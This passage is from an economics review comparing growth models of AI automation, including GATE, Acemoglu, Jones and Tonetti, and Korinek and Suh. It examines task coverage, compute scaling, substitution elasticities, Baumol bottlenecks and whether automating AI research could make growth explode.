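A model like GATE needs an estimate of how much computing power full automation would take, and that amount is very uncertain. Most growth economists avoid this problem by measuring what existing AI tools can do and holding that fixed, or by assuming a pace of automation and leaving its causes out of the model. The choice of approach can change a forecast of annual growth by more than ten percentage points.

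### Three ways to set task coverage

Acemoglu and several other forecasters in Cunningham's compendium use a fixed set of tasks. Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in a forecast for Europe, put exposure to AI at 19.9 percent and took its other main inputs from Acemoglu. The IMF looked only five years ahead because its method doesn't capture longer-term transformation.

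Korinek and Suh instead assume that the complexity of tasks machines can do grows at a steady exponential rate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes a path for computing power, as Restrepo does. Automation spreads in these models, but nothing in the economy can speed it up or slow it down.

Other modelers tie automation to something the economy produces. This is computing power in GATE, ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model, and data in Farboodi and colleagues' model. In that last model, as firms produce things, they generate records of how the work is done, and those records are used to train AI to do more of it.

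| Model | What determines task coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | fixed at 4.6% of tasks | under 0.1 point of extra growth a year |
| Korinek and Suh | an assumed path | growth of 2% or 18% a year, depending on the path |
| GATE | computing power, which grows with investment | 30% a year by 2035 |
| Jones and Tonetti | ideas, which grow with research spending | 2.5% a year by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 |
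| Farboodi and colleagues | data, which grow with production | an explosion, if capital can accumulate |

These models differ in many other ways, but Korinek and Suh's model can isolate the effect of this choice. If machines never became able to do more tasks, growth would eventually fall to zero, because the model has no other source of lasting progress. With everything else unchanged, raising the assumed pace of automation from 1 to 9 percent of the remaining human tasks a year raises long-run growth from 2 to 18 percent.

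Models that derive automation from the economy don't always forecast fast growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up slowly, largely because research spending can grow only as fast as GDP, whereas GATE's planner can quickly put a much larger share of output into AI.

Jones and Tonetti attribute most US productivity growth since 1950 to the automation of new tasks, so a fixed set of tasks is clearly the wrong assumption over long periods. Over ten years the error is smaller, but it may still matter. At their estimated rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines take over about 16 percent of the remaining human tasks in a decade, while Acemoglu estimates that AI will take on 4.6 percent of all tasks. The comparison is rough, because the two figures count tasks differently and Acemoglu leaves out automation by other machines, but it suggests that his estimate gives AI a small role even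 compared with ordinary automation.

### What happens if AI can do everything

Acemoglu's formula multiplies the share of tasks that AI takes on by an average cost saving of 14.4 percent. The table below holds that saving fixed and changes only the share of tasks. The exact gains allow for any σ between 0 and 1.

| Tasks AI takes on | TFP gain from the formula | Extra TFP growth over ten years | Exact TFP gain |
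|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.66% | 0.07 points a year | 0.7% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 0.4 points a year | 4.5 to 4.8% |
| 60% | 8.7% | 0.8 points a year | 9.5 to 9.8% |
| 100% | 14.4% | 1.4 points a year | 16.9% |

Even in the last row, the gain is a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Once AI does every task 14.4 percent more cheaply, no tasks are left to automate, and growth returns to its earlier rate. AI keeps adding to growth only if its costs keep falling. If the cost of every task fell by another 14.4 percent each decade, productivity would grow by about 1.6 percent a year from this source. For this source alone to produce growth of 30 percent a year, the cost of every task would have to fall by 23 percent a year.

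The formula fails when savings are large. The largest gain it can give is 100 percent, or a doubling of output, when AI does every task for free. But if AI did every task at a tenth of today's cost, the same resources would produce ten times as much, a gain of 900 percent. The formula would put that gain at 90 percent.

A more basic limit of the formula is that it takes the amount of labor as given. If investment can produce AI workers, most growth comes from adding more of them. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy grows fast with no improvement in technology, and a forecaster who looked only at TFP would miss that growth.

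Conversely, AI that can do more tasks adds little if the economy can't build more of it. Tadepalli (2026) shows this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using a model of AI research in which computing hardware is fixed. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 researchers and enough computers to do the work of another 1,000. Once AI can do half of the laboratory's tasks, total research effort equals that of 2,000 people. If AI then learns to do the other half, the total is still 2,000, because the laboratory has only spread the same computers across more tasks. To raise the total, it needs either more computers or more efficient software.

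The same is true of the whole economy in Farboodi and colleagues' model, where growth explodes only if capital can accumulate. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) attributes a related finding to Trammell and Korinek, who show how machines can reproduce themselves if automation is extensive enough.

### How the 2023 estimates have aged

AI has improved a great deal since researchers made the ratings behind Acemoglu's exposure figure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, note that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench, a widely used software engineering test, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024.

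*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on ordinary work, using more than 6,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations. Workers experienced in each task graded the answers. Across all the models, 60 percent of the answers were usable without edits, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend has continued, the rate is now almost 80 percent. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most of their tasks by 2030, but they call this an upper bound because progress in computing may slow.

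This study doesn't show what share of all work AI can do, because it covers only tasks with a text component for which GPT-4 had estimated a time saving of at least 10 percent. Within that group, it shows AI getting steadily more reliable. Reliability may be where the 2023 estimates are most out of date, since some of them were already high for office work. Anthropic reports that a broad exposure score based on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings covers 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90 percent in office and administrative jobs. Few desk tasks could be added to those already rated as exposed, but AI can do the exposed tasks better and more cheaply.

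The results also bear on Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks. AI Frontiers contrasts it with Korinek's view that tasks lie on a continuous range of difficulty and that AI gradually masters harder ones. In the tests by Mertens and colleagues, AI succeeded at 65 percent of text tasks from health practitioners' jobs and 61 percent from teaching, compared with 56 percent from computing. It did worst at legal work, with 50 percent. A lack of clear measures of success therefore doesn't seem to prevent AI from doing a task. But the health tasks were much shorter than the computing ones, and every prompt contained all the information needed. Finding out what matters about a patient is a large part of a doctor's job, so the tests don't refute Acemoglu's point about context.

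AI Frontiers suggests watching wages to settle the question. If copywriters' pay falls but nurses' and teachers' pay doesn't, Acemoglu's distinction is probably right. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably starting to do the harder work too. As of May 2026, AI Frontiers had found no such narrowing.

### Longer tasks and higher success rates

The research organization METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human would need. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled every four to seven months on METR's software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues find a shorter doubling time of 2.7 months on their wider range of work, but they warn against relying on that estimate.

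In Mertens and colleagues' data, AI's success hardly depends on how long a task takes people. The success rate is only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that take ten times as long, so a small improvement in success corresponds to a large increase in the length of task AI can do at a given success rate. That length grew more than fortyfold over the 15 months in which success on 90-minute tasks rose by ten points. It also depends heavily on the success rate required. Frontier models could do 90-minute tasks 60 percent of the time in mid-2024, but throughout the study, the longest tasks they could do 80 percent of the time took people about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track failures, which have halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

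The difference matters because growth models need the share of tasks that AI can do, which neither measure gives directly. Tadepalli estimates this share for AI research by combining METR's trend with the distribution of task lengths. Suppose that half of the tasks longer than any given length are more than four times that length. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every six months, the share of tasks it cannot do halves every year. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, that share falls by 1 percent a year. A modeler who used the faster figure would get full-speed automation almost immediately, but that figure counts tasks that AI completes only half the time, which a firm cannot hand over completely.

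Data on actual use give a more modest picture than either measure. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a representative sample of US workers and called adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do. Exposure scores explain only some of the differences in adoption. AI may also be able to do more than people use it for. In the survey for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people said AI could do more of their work than records of Claude's use in their occupations suggested, and over 35 percent expected it to be able to do most of their work within a year.

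### The case for modeling computing power

A ten-year forecast requires an estimate of what AI will be able to do at the end of the decade. Measuring exposure again every year would show only what AI can do at the time. Modelers can base the estimate on computing power, which they can count and which has driven much of the progress so far.

*GATE* makes this case using scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how an AI system's performance improves as developers use more computing power to train it. The paper argues that few other factors predict AI progress as well as effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Studies cited in *GATE* find that better software has halved the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Combined with Korinek's estimate of fourfold yearly growth in computing power, this means effective compute grows about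 seven- to tenfold a year.

Tying AI's abilities to computing power also lets a model show how events affect automation. In GATE, automation slows if investors lose interest, chip production falls behind or a government taxes hardware. A model based on a fixed set of tasks or a trend line can't show these effects. Mertens and colleagues name limits to computing power as a reason their projection may be too fast, but their equation contains only AI models' release dates, so they can't estimate how much those limits would matter.

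### The case against

The weak point is the step from computing power to jobs. Scaling laws predict how far an AI system's errors will fall, but no comparable law predicts which tasks it will then be able to do at work. GATE assumes that, above a certain threshold, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. It uses this relationship for simplicity, and users can replace it with any other. GATE also sets the share of tasks that AI can already do at whatever level makes the model's spending on computing match actual spending, rather than measuring that share directly.

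The slope of that line depends on the FLOP gap and can determine the answer. The table below varies only the gap, assuming that full automation takes 10^36.5 FLOP, GATE's default, and that developers have reached 10^33.5. The last column shows how large the economy could become, relative to one without AI, if AI labor for the automated tasks were unlimited.

| FLOP gap | Tasks AI can do | Largest possible economy |
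|---|---|---|
| a factor of 10^2 | 10% | 1.3 times as large |
| a factor of 10^5.9 (GATE's default) | 54% | 7 times as large |
| a factor of 10^8 | 66% | 16 times as large |

Uncertainty about the endpoint also makes the timing uncertain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the two ends of Epoch AI's plausible range, 10^33 and 10^41 FLOP, are eight years apart. If growth slows to threefold a year, they are about 17 years apart.

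A single measure of effective compute also fails to distinguish improvements that let AI do existing tasks with less computing power from those that make new tasks possible. *GATE* acknowledges this and says that too little is known about how the two are related to model them separately. Tadepalli separates them, but finds that published estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ about tenfold. Mertens and colleagues find that larger models beat smaller ones of the same age mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length, which also suggests that progress has more than one dimension.

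Data could become scarcer than computing power, but GATE leaves it out. Farboodi and colleagues describe a growing view among computer scientists that bigger training runs may not be enough, because many jobs depend on knowledge that people pick up only by doing them. AI developers would then need records of that work, which accumulate only as fast as people and machines do it. Records of physical work would be even harder to get, since collecting data with robots is expensive.

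Research cited in *GATE* finds that the time needed to move data between chips could also severely restrict training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even with *GATE*'s maximum gains from better algorithms and from letting AI work longer on hard problems, full automation would take a run of about 10^30 ordinary FLOP, within that range.

Evidence since 2023 is strong enough to reject the assumption that AI can do only a fixed set of tasks in forecasts of ten years or more, but it doesn't establish a particular curve relating computing power to the jobs AI can do. A modeler can reasonably include computing power, but should then report how the result changes across a wide range of curves. GATE is designed to let users do this, although people usually quote its default result.

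### Economists who expect capable AI and moderate growth

An economist can accept that AI will soon do much more than Acemoglu assumes and still expect fairly ordinary growth. Suppose AI takes on 60 percent of all tasks within ten years and cuts the labor cost of those tasks by 40 percent, the saving that Aghion and Bunel use. With Acemoglu's labor share, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 13 percent, or 1.2 points a year. That would raise GDP growth by about 1.8 points, to a little under 4 percent in the United States, which would be the fastest sustained growth in decades but far from explosive.

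Jones accepts even stronger claims about AI's potential abilities, including superhuman software engineering, but still expects weak links to delay the large economic gains.

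## How strongly unautomated tasks hold back output

Jones's case for slow gains builds on Baumol's cost disease, an effect that William Baumol described in the 1960s using live music as an example. A string quartet still needs four players and about as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, so musicians' productivity has hardly risen. Their pay has risen anyway, because orchestras would otherwise lose people to employers whose workers have become far more productive. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

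Whether Baumol's cost disease slows the whole economy depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose people spend equally on two activities, and one becomes ten times cheaper relative to the other. If σ is 2, buyers switch to the cheaper activity until it takes 91 percent of their spending. If σ is 1, spending stays evenly split. If σ is 0.5, the cheaper activity's share falls to 24 percent, and if σ is 0.3, to 17 percent. Total growth is roughly the average of growth in the two activities, weighted by spending. When σ is below 1, spending shifts toward the activity that isn't improving, so total growth falls toward that activity's rate.

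The same thing can happen inside a single job. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and faster scan reading makes the other parts more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over everything they do.

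### The gain from unlimited output of some tasks

How much would output rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts? Jones and Tonetti derive a formula that needs only σ and the tasks' share of costs. They start from the usual production function, written as a sum with one term per task:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Σᵢ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ).

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i and αᵢ is its importance. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the term for a task with infinite output is zero. In a competitive market, each task's fraction of the sum equals its share of costs. If the unlimited tasks account for a share s of costs, their terms vanish and 1 − s of the sum remains. Solving for output gives

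new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Labor earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. On that assumption, cognitive work accounts for about one third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive labor |
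|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones tells audiences that infinite software would make people "just 2% richer", which is the result when σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 would give less than half that gain. According to Conversable Economist, Jones estimates in a summer essay that replacing all cognitive labor would raise output by 19 percent, even if that labor makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, the value in a later draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper. At 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

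Gains can be large even with tight bottlenecks if machines take over most of the work. Jones writes in his slides that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong "can have modest effects". But if all 20 cost the same, the economy in the formula becomes 2.3 times as large at a σ of 0.3 and 17 times as large at 0.6.

GATE's default substitution parameter, −0.65, corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. But the 84 percent in the table is only a rough guide to GATE, because GATE applies σ only to labor tasks and treats capital separately.

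### One-time gains and lasting growth

All the gains in the table are level effects. If the 19 percent gain from cognitive labor arrived over 20 years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and the 84 percent gain would add about 3 points.

Growth can keep accelerating only if machines keep taking over new tasks. Suppose they take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year and do them at almost no cost, while workers move to the tasks that are left and capital keeps pace. Output then grows by roughly x/(1 − σ) a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year, output would grow 2.4 percent a year if σ is 0.3 and 4.3 percent if σ is 0.6. For output to grow 30 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.3 and 10 percent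 if σ is 0.6.

Doubling σ therefore changes the required pace of automation by less than a factor of two. With either value of σ, the required pace is about six to ten times the past pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate. A forecast of explosive growth thus depends more on much faster automation than on a high σ.

### What the estimates of σ measure

Modelers have no direct estimate of σ for the tasks that AI might take over, so they use estimates from studies of other kinds of substitution. The closest study is Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2021), which uses linked records of Danish workers and firms from 1995 to 2015. It divides manufacturing firms' workers into production workers, tech workers (such as engineers and skilled technicians) and everyone else, and estimates a σ of 0.49 between the groups, which means that when one group's relative wage rises by 10 percent,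 firms cut their relative use of that group by about 5 percent.

Comparing wages with hiring would give a misleading estimate, because a firm whose engineers become more productive may hire more of them and pay them more. Humlum avoids this problem by using each firm's wages and hiring from the year before, which a surprise change in productivity this year can't have affected. Humlum knew of no earlier estimate of substitution between workers' tasks inside firms.

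Most of the other evidence concerns substitution between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues, who survey earlier estimates and argue for an average of 0.3; Young, who estimates 0.4 to 0.5; and Oberfield and Raval, who estimate 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do and also give them tasks that people used to do. Estimates of capital-labor substitution include both responses, whereas σ in a task model should include only the first.

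This reasoning supports a value below most of the estimates, though not 0.3 specifically. It also casts doubt on *GATE*'s default, which comes from estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for whole economies. A second problem is that those estimates measure substitution between capital and labor, while *GATE* uses them for substitution between labor tasks. Humlum's figure is less exposed to this problem because it compares groups of workers. It could still be too high if firms shift some duties from engineers to technicians when engineers are expensive.

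Even a perfect estimate of substitution between occupations might not apply to AI. The steps within a job may be needed in nearly fixed proportions. A surgeon, for example, can't make up for skipping the stitches by planning the operation better. Substitution between occupations or industries is often easier because customers can switch to a different product.

Studies of σ rely on fairly small differences in wages and prices, while takeoff modelers consider AI labor that grows a thousandfold, and σ may not be the same for changes that large. If office work became cheap, people might at first buy more insurance and fewer house repairs, and σ would look high. But insurers also need people to inspect damaged houses. Once people had made most of the easy switches, the need for inspectors would hold back output and σ would be lower. A model with a constant σ can't represent this fall, or a rise.

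### Computing's share of income

Computing has become enormously cheaper over a long period. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US private business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses use far more computing than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Jones and Tonetti argue that this is exactly what we would expect if σ is below 1, and that it may reveal a lot about the effects of AI.

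Computers' share of income has fallen surprisingly little, though. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, it falls about a thousandfold in 25 years. With a σ of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share would have fallen from 4.3 percent to about 0.03 percent. With a σ of 0.6, it would have fallen to about 0.3 percent, a tenth of the actual share.

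Businesses kept the share up by finding new uses for computers. Income data alone can't separate the effect of new uses from that of σ, because the data fit both a σ of 0.3 with rapidly spreading uses and a σ of about 0.95 with no new uses. Computers clearly did spread to new uses, which makes the lower value more plausible, but the data can't confirm any particular number.

European data suggest easier substitution. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* finds that computing, communications equipment and intellectual property together are gross substitutes for labor, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital complements labor. General capital-labor estimates may therefore be a poor guide to AI, which has more in common with software than with buildings. The finding is still consistent with a low σ between tasks, because the elasticity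 between this capital and labor could be above 1 if computers took over work that people used to do.

The history of computing is good evidence that one very cheap input doesn't make everything else abundant, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can also do the surrounding work. Computers have needed people to decide what to calculate and to act on the answers. If AI takes over those steps too, it removes bottlenecks that cheaper computers left in place.

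### GATE with tighter bottlenecks

Potlogea and Ho conclude from their work with GATE that "Baumol effects are overrated". They base this partly on runs with stricter bottlenecks. They give no growth rates for those runs, but GATE's equations show how the ceiling on output depends on the substitution parameter, ρ. The table below assumes unlimited AI labor for the automated tasks, workers who can move freely to the remaining tasks, and capital that grows in line with output. It covers the full range that *GATE* allows for ρ, plus Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. The last three columns give the size of the largest possible economy relative to one without AI.

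| ρ | σ | 30% of labor tasks automated | 50% automated | 70% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 4.2 times |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 5.6 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 0.61 | 2.5 times | 5.8 times | 21 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 8.5 times | 64 times | 1,400 times |

Early explosive growth is sensitive to the choice of σ. With 30 percent of tasks automated, an economy growing 20 percent a year would reach its ceiling in about five years at the default σ, but in less than three at a σ of 0.3.

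Potlogea and Ho's cautious run, which shows 12 percent growth at 40 percent automation, also uses the default σ. Because workers in that run can't change tasks, a σ of 0.3 would lower the ceiling on output from 2.2 to about 1.24 times its starting level, so 12 percent growth could last only about two years without further automation. This makes the run weaker evidence against Baumol effects than it appears.

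Potlogea and Ho's argument is stronger for later stages of automation. At 90 percent automation, even a σ of 0.3 allows an economy 27 times as large, and at full automation σ no longer matters because AI can expand every labor task. They also worry that adding more and more bottlenecks to restrain the model's growth would force it to give a desired answer. That concern is fair for new features, but σ is already in the model, and the evidence allows values well below the default.

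Jones and Tonetti's paper is the growth economists' fullest answer, although it doesn't discuss GATE's results in detail. They cite Epoch AI's work among studies showing that explosive growth is theoretically possible, and describe their own contribution as measuring past automation and working out what it implies. Their model can also produce explosive growth, so their disagreement with Potlogea and Ho is about how much growth is possible before machines take over the weak links, and how long it will take for machines to do so.

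### Differences beyond σ

The 19 percent gain from unlimited cognitive labor is very small compared with GATE's results, partly because the formula holds the rest of the economy fixed. In the formula, displaced accountants and programmers find no other work, and firms build no extra machines. Jones and Tonetti offer the calculation as a warm-up, and their full model allows both adjustments. The table below adds them one at a time, starting from an economy in which cognitive labor, other labor and capital each account for a third of costs. The figures give the size of the economy relative to its starting level.

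| What adjusts | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 1.84 times |
| Cognitive workers move to other human tasks | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| Capital also grows in line with output | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.7 times |

The two adjustments raise the result more than doubling σ does. With σ kept at 0.3, they raise it from 1.19 times to 2.7 times, while doubling σ without them raises it only to 1.84 times. Jones and Tonetti themselves assume that the economy invests a fifth of its output, which implies that capital would eventually grow in line with output.

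How quickly workers would move is uncertain. The *GATE* paper says that its default of instant movement may give a "relatively aggressive estimate" of AI's impact, and calls the opposite assumption "extremely conservative". Humlum finds that industrial robots lowered Danish production workers' real wages by 5.4 percent, and that the loss would have been eight times as large if workers hadn't changed occupations in response. Older production workers bore most of the harm.

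AI may leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, finds that automation and AI tend to affect groups of occupations that need similar skills. The jobs a displaced worker could most easily take are then affected too, so few people move and wage gaps widen. In Fan's model, this limited mobility persists through the transition. The outcome in the second row of the table could therefore take many years to arrive.

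The models also differ in how labor combines with capital. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the tasks that machines do are also weak links. If all human labor became infinitely productive while the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same, output would rise by only 60 percent at a σ of 0.3. In GATE, the elasticity between capital and the combined labor of people and AI is 1, so the same change would raise output without limit.

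Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1, which favors Jones and Tonetti on this point. But firms can build more capital, so a shortage of it delays growth without capping it permanently. The delay depends on how much the economy invests and how fast it can build factories and power plants. GATE includes some of this delay by making rapid investment more expensive.

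The models differ most in how fast machines take on new tasks, because GATE's planner can shift output into AI much faster than Jones and Tonetti's fixed research share allows. With a σ of 0.3, GATE would have lower growth rates at each stage of automation but would still move toward full automation. A σ of 0.6 would strengthen the feedback in Jones and Tonetti's model, but the model still wouldn't let investors invest heavily in AI workers.

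GATE also has a setting for land and other inputs in fixed supply, which is zero by default. If it were 0.1, doubling all machines, buildings, people and AI workers would raise output by 87 percent instead of 100 percent. Growth from investment alone would then gradually fade, as it does in Korinek and Suh's version with fixed minerals.

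## Whether automating research makes growth feed on itself

New ideas can keep an economy growing even when land or minerals run short. People have done most of the research so far, and their number can't double every year, but the number of AI systems doing research might. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Growth theory gives conditions under which Good would be right and others under which the process would die out.

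Most of the recent research is about an explosion in AI's abilities, which would be a different event from an explosion in GDP.

### The idea production function

The equation that economists use for research is called the idea production function. Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. It can be written as

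growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β,

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a fixed research staff makes slower and slower progress. Models with this property are called semi-endogenous: research drives growth, but lasting growth needs a research effort that keeps expanding.

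Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For the US economy, they estimate that productivity rises 0.32 percent for each 1 percent of extra research. This is an estimate of λ/β, so if λ is 1, β is about 3.1. Each time productivity doubles, the next 1 percent improvement then takes nearly nine times as much research, and research has to grow by more than 6 percent a year to keep productivity growing at 2 percent.

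AI software has improved much faster than the economy has grown. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 system, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But AI companies hired many more researchers and bought many more computers in those years, so this figure alone doesn't show how quickly ideas about AI software get harder to find.

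### When AI researchers outrun diminishing returns

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed set of computers. Once the software is twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, so A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The table shows one case on each side of that line. In both, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

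| | λ/β = 1.25 | λ/β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling takes | 10 months | 14 months |
| Tenth doubling takes | 3 months | 4.8 years |
| Ten doublings take | 5.8 years | 25 years |
| Ten doublings with a fixed human staff | about 340 years | about 4,200 years |

In the first case, efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. Real software would reach some physical limit before that. GATE, for example, caps the gain from better algorithms at a factor of 10,000, which the first case would reach after about six and a half years.

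The last row shows that automating research matters a great deal whether or not it causes an explosion. With λ/β at 0.8, there is no explosion, but AI researchers still complete ten doublings in 25 years, while a fixed human staff would need thousands of years.

### One step that only people can do

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that AI that replaces people in producing ideas could in principle lead to a singularity, where growth becomes infinitely fast at some finite date. But as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarizes the result, growth in practice stays limited by whatever is hard to improve.

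A single essential step can prevent the singularity. Suppose people keep a tenth of the steps in research and the elasticity of substitution between steps (σ) is 0.5. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for the whole economy, unlimited AI labor for the other steps raises research effort at most 100-fold. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again.

The economy could still gain a lot before then. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate, productivity would be 4.4 times as high by the time growth fell back to its starting rate. For AI software with a λ/β of 1.25, the gain would be about 300-fold. The same bottleneck rules out a singularity in both cases but allows a far larger gain in AI software than in GDP.

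Benjamin Jones returned to the subject in 2025, applying Baumol's cost disease to research to argue that the steps that are hard to speed up limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. Extra computing power for AI researchers then adds less and less unless the number of human researchers grows too. In AI research the slow step may be what Cunningham and colleagues call "taste", the judgment of which ideas are worth trying. In other fields the slow step is often physical. For example, a clinical trial can take two years however many promising molecules AI proposes, which is one reason to expect automation to speed up software research before medicine.

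AI may also change which ideas researchers look for. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms can combine similar ideas, which is safe but yields small improvements, or distant ideas, which is risky but can yield large improvements. AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, but it also helps competitors overtake a successful inventor sooner, which shortens the monopoly that makes a risky project worthwhile. Under some conditions, automating research first pushes firms toward radical inventions and later back toward incremental ones.

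Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that natural scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6 percent. Scientists who were already productive may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

### Loops that run through several fields

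The most direct challenge to the bottleneck view is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a colleague. It models research as an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Better chips, for example, can run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. The model combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, like the flywheel in Jones and Tonetti's model, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

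Several feedback loops can together accelerate progress even if each is too weak to do so alone, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every field draws on the same pool of AI researchers, and σ between AI and human research is 1. Each field then contributes its λ/β multiplied by the share of its research that AI does, and progress accelerates if the contributions add up to more than 1. Fully automated software research with a λ/β of 0.8 contributes 0.8, which is not enough by itself. For chips, Davidson's 2023 report put λ/β at 5.2, so automating 5 percent of chip research adds 0.05 × 5.2, or 0.26. That raises the total to 1.06, which is above the threshold. The economic loop would add a little more.

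Davidson and colleagues calibrate their own simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The 5 percent looks easy to reach, but the six-year figure also depends on full automation of software research, which is a much stronger assumption.

They reply to Aghion, Jones and Jones that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In the example with σ at 0.5, research effort could rise at most 100-fold if people kept a tenth of the steps, and 400-fold if they kept a twentieth. Each further halving would quadruple the limit again. The two papers therefore differ mainly over whether the last human steps are impossible to automate or only take longer.

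Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop alone could sustain accelerating AI progress: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds rest on a qualitative argument. The order makes sense, since building more chips of an existing design doesn't depend on finding new ideas. But chip production is also the slowest loop, because a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can change its software in a day.

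### Whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power

The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories, but AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the outcome depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor. If σ is above 1, more careful thought can replace experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still λ/β above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers caps research effort. Software progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

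They estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If a company responds by buying a lot more computing per employee, computing and employees are probably good substitutes. With 27 yearly observations, this method gives a σ of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then try a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown so fast that an experiment of that size has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing has become cheaper. The companies kept shifting their spending toward computing anyway, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically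 indistinguishable from zero.

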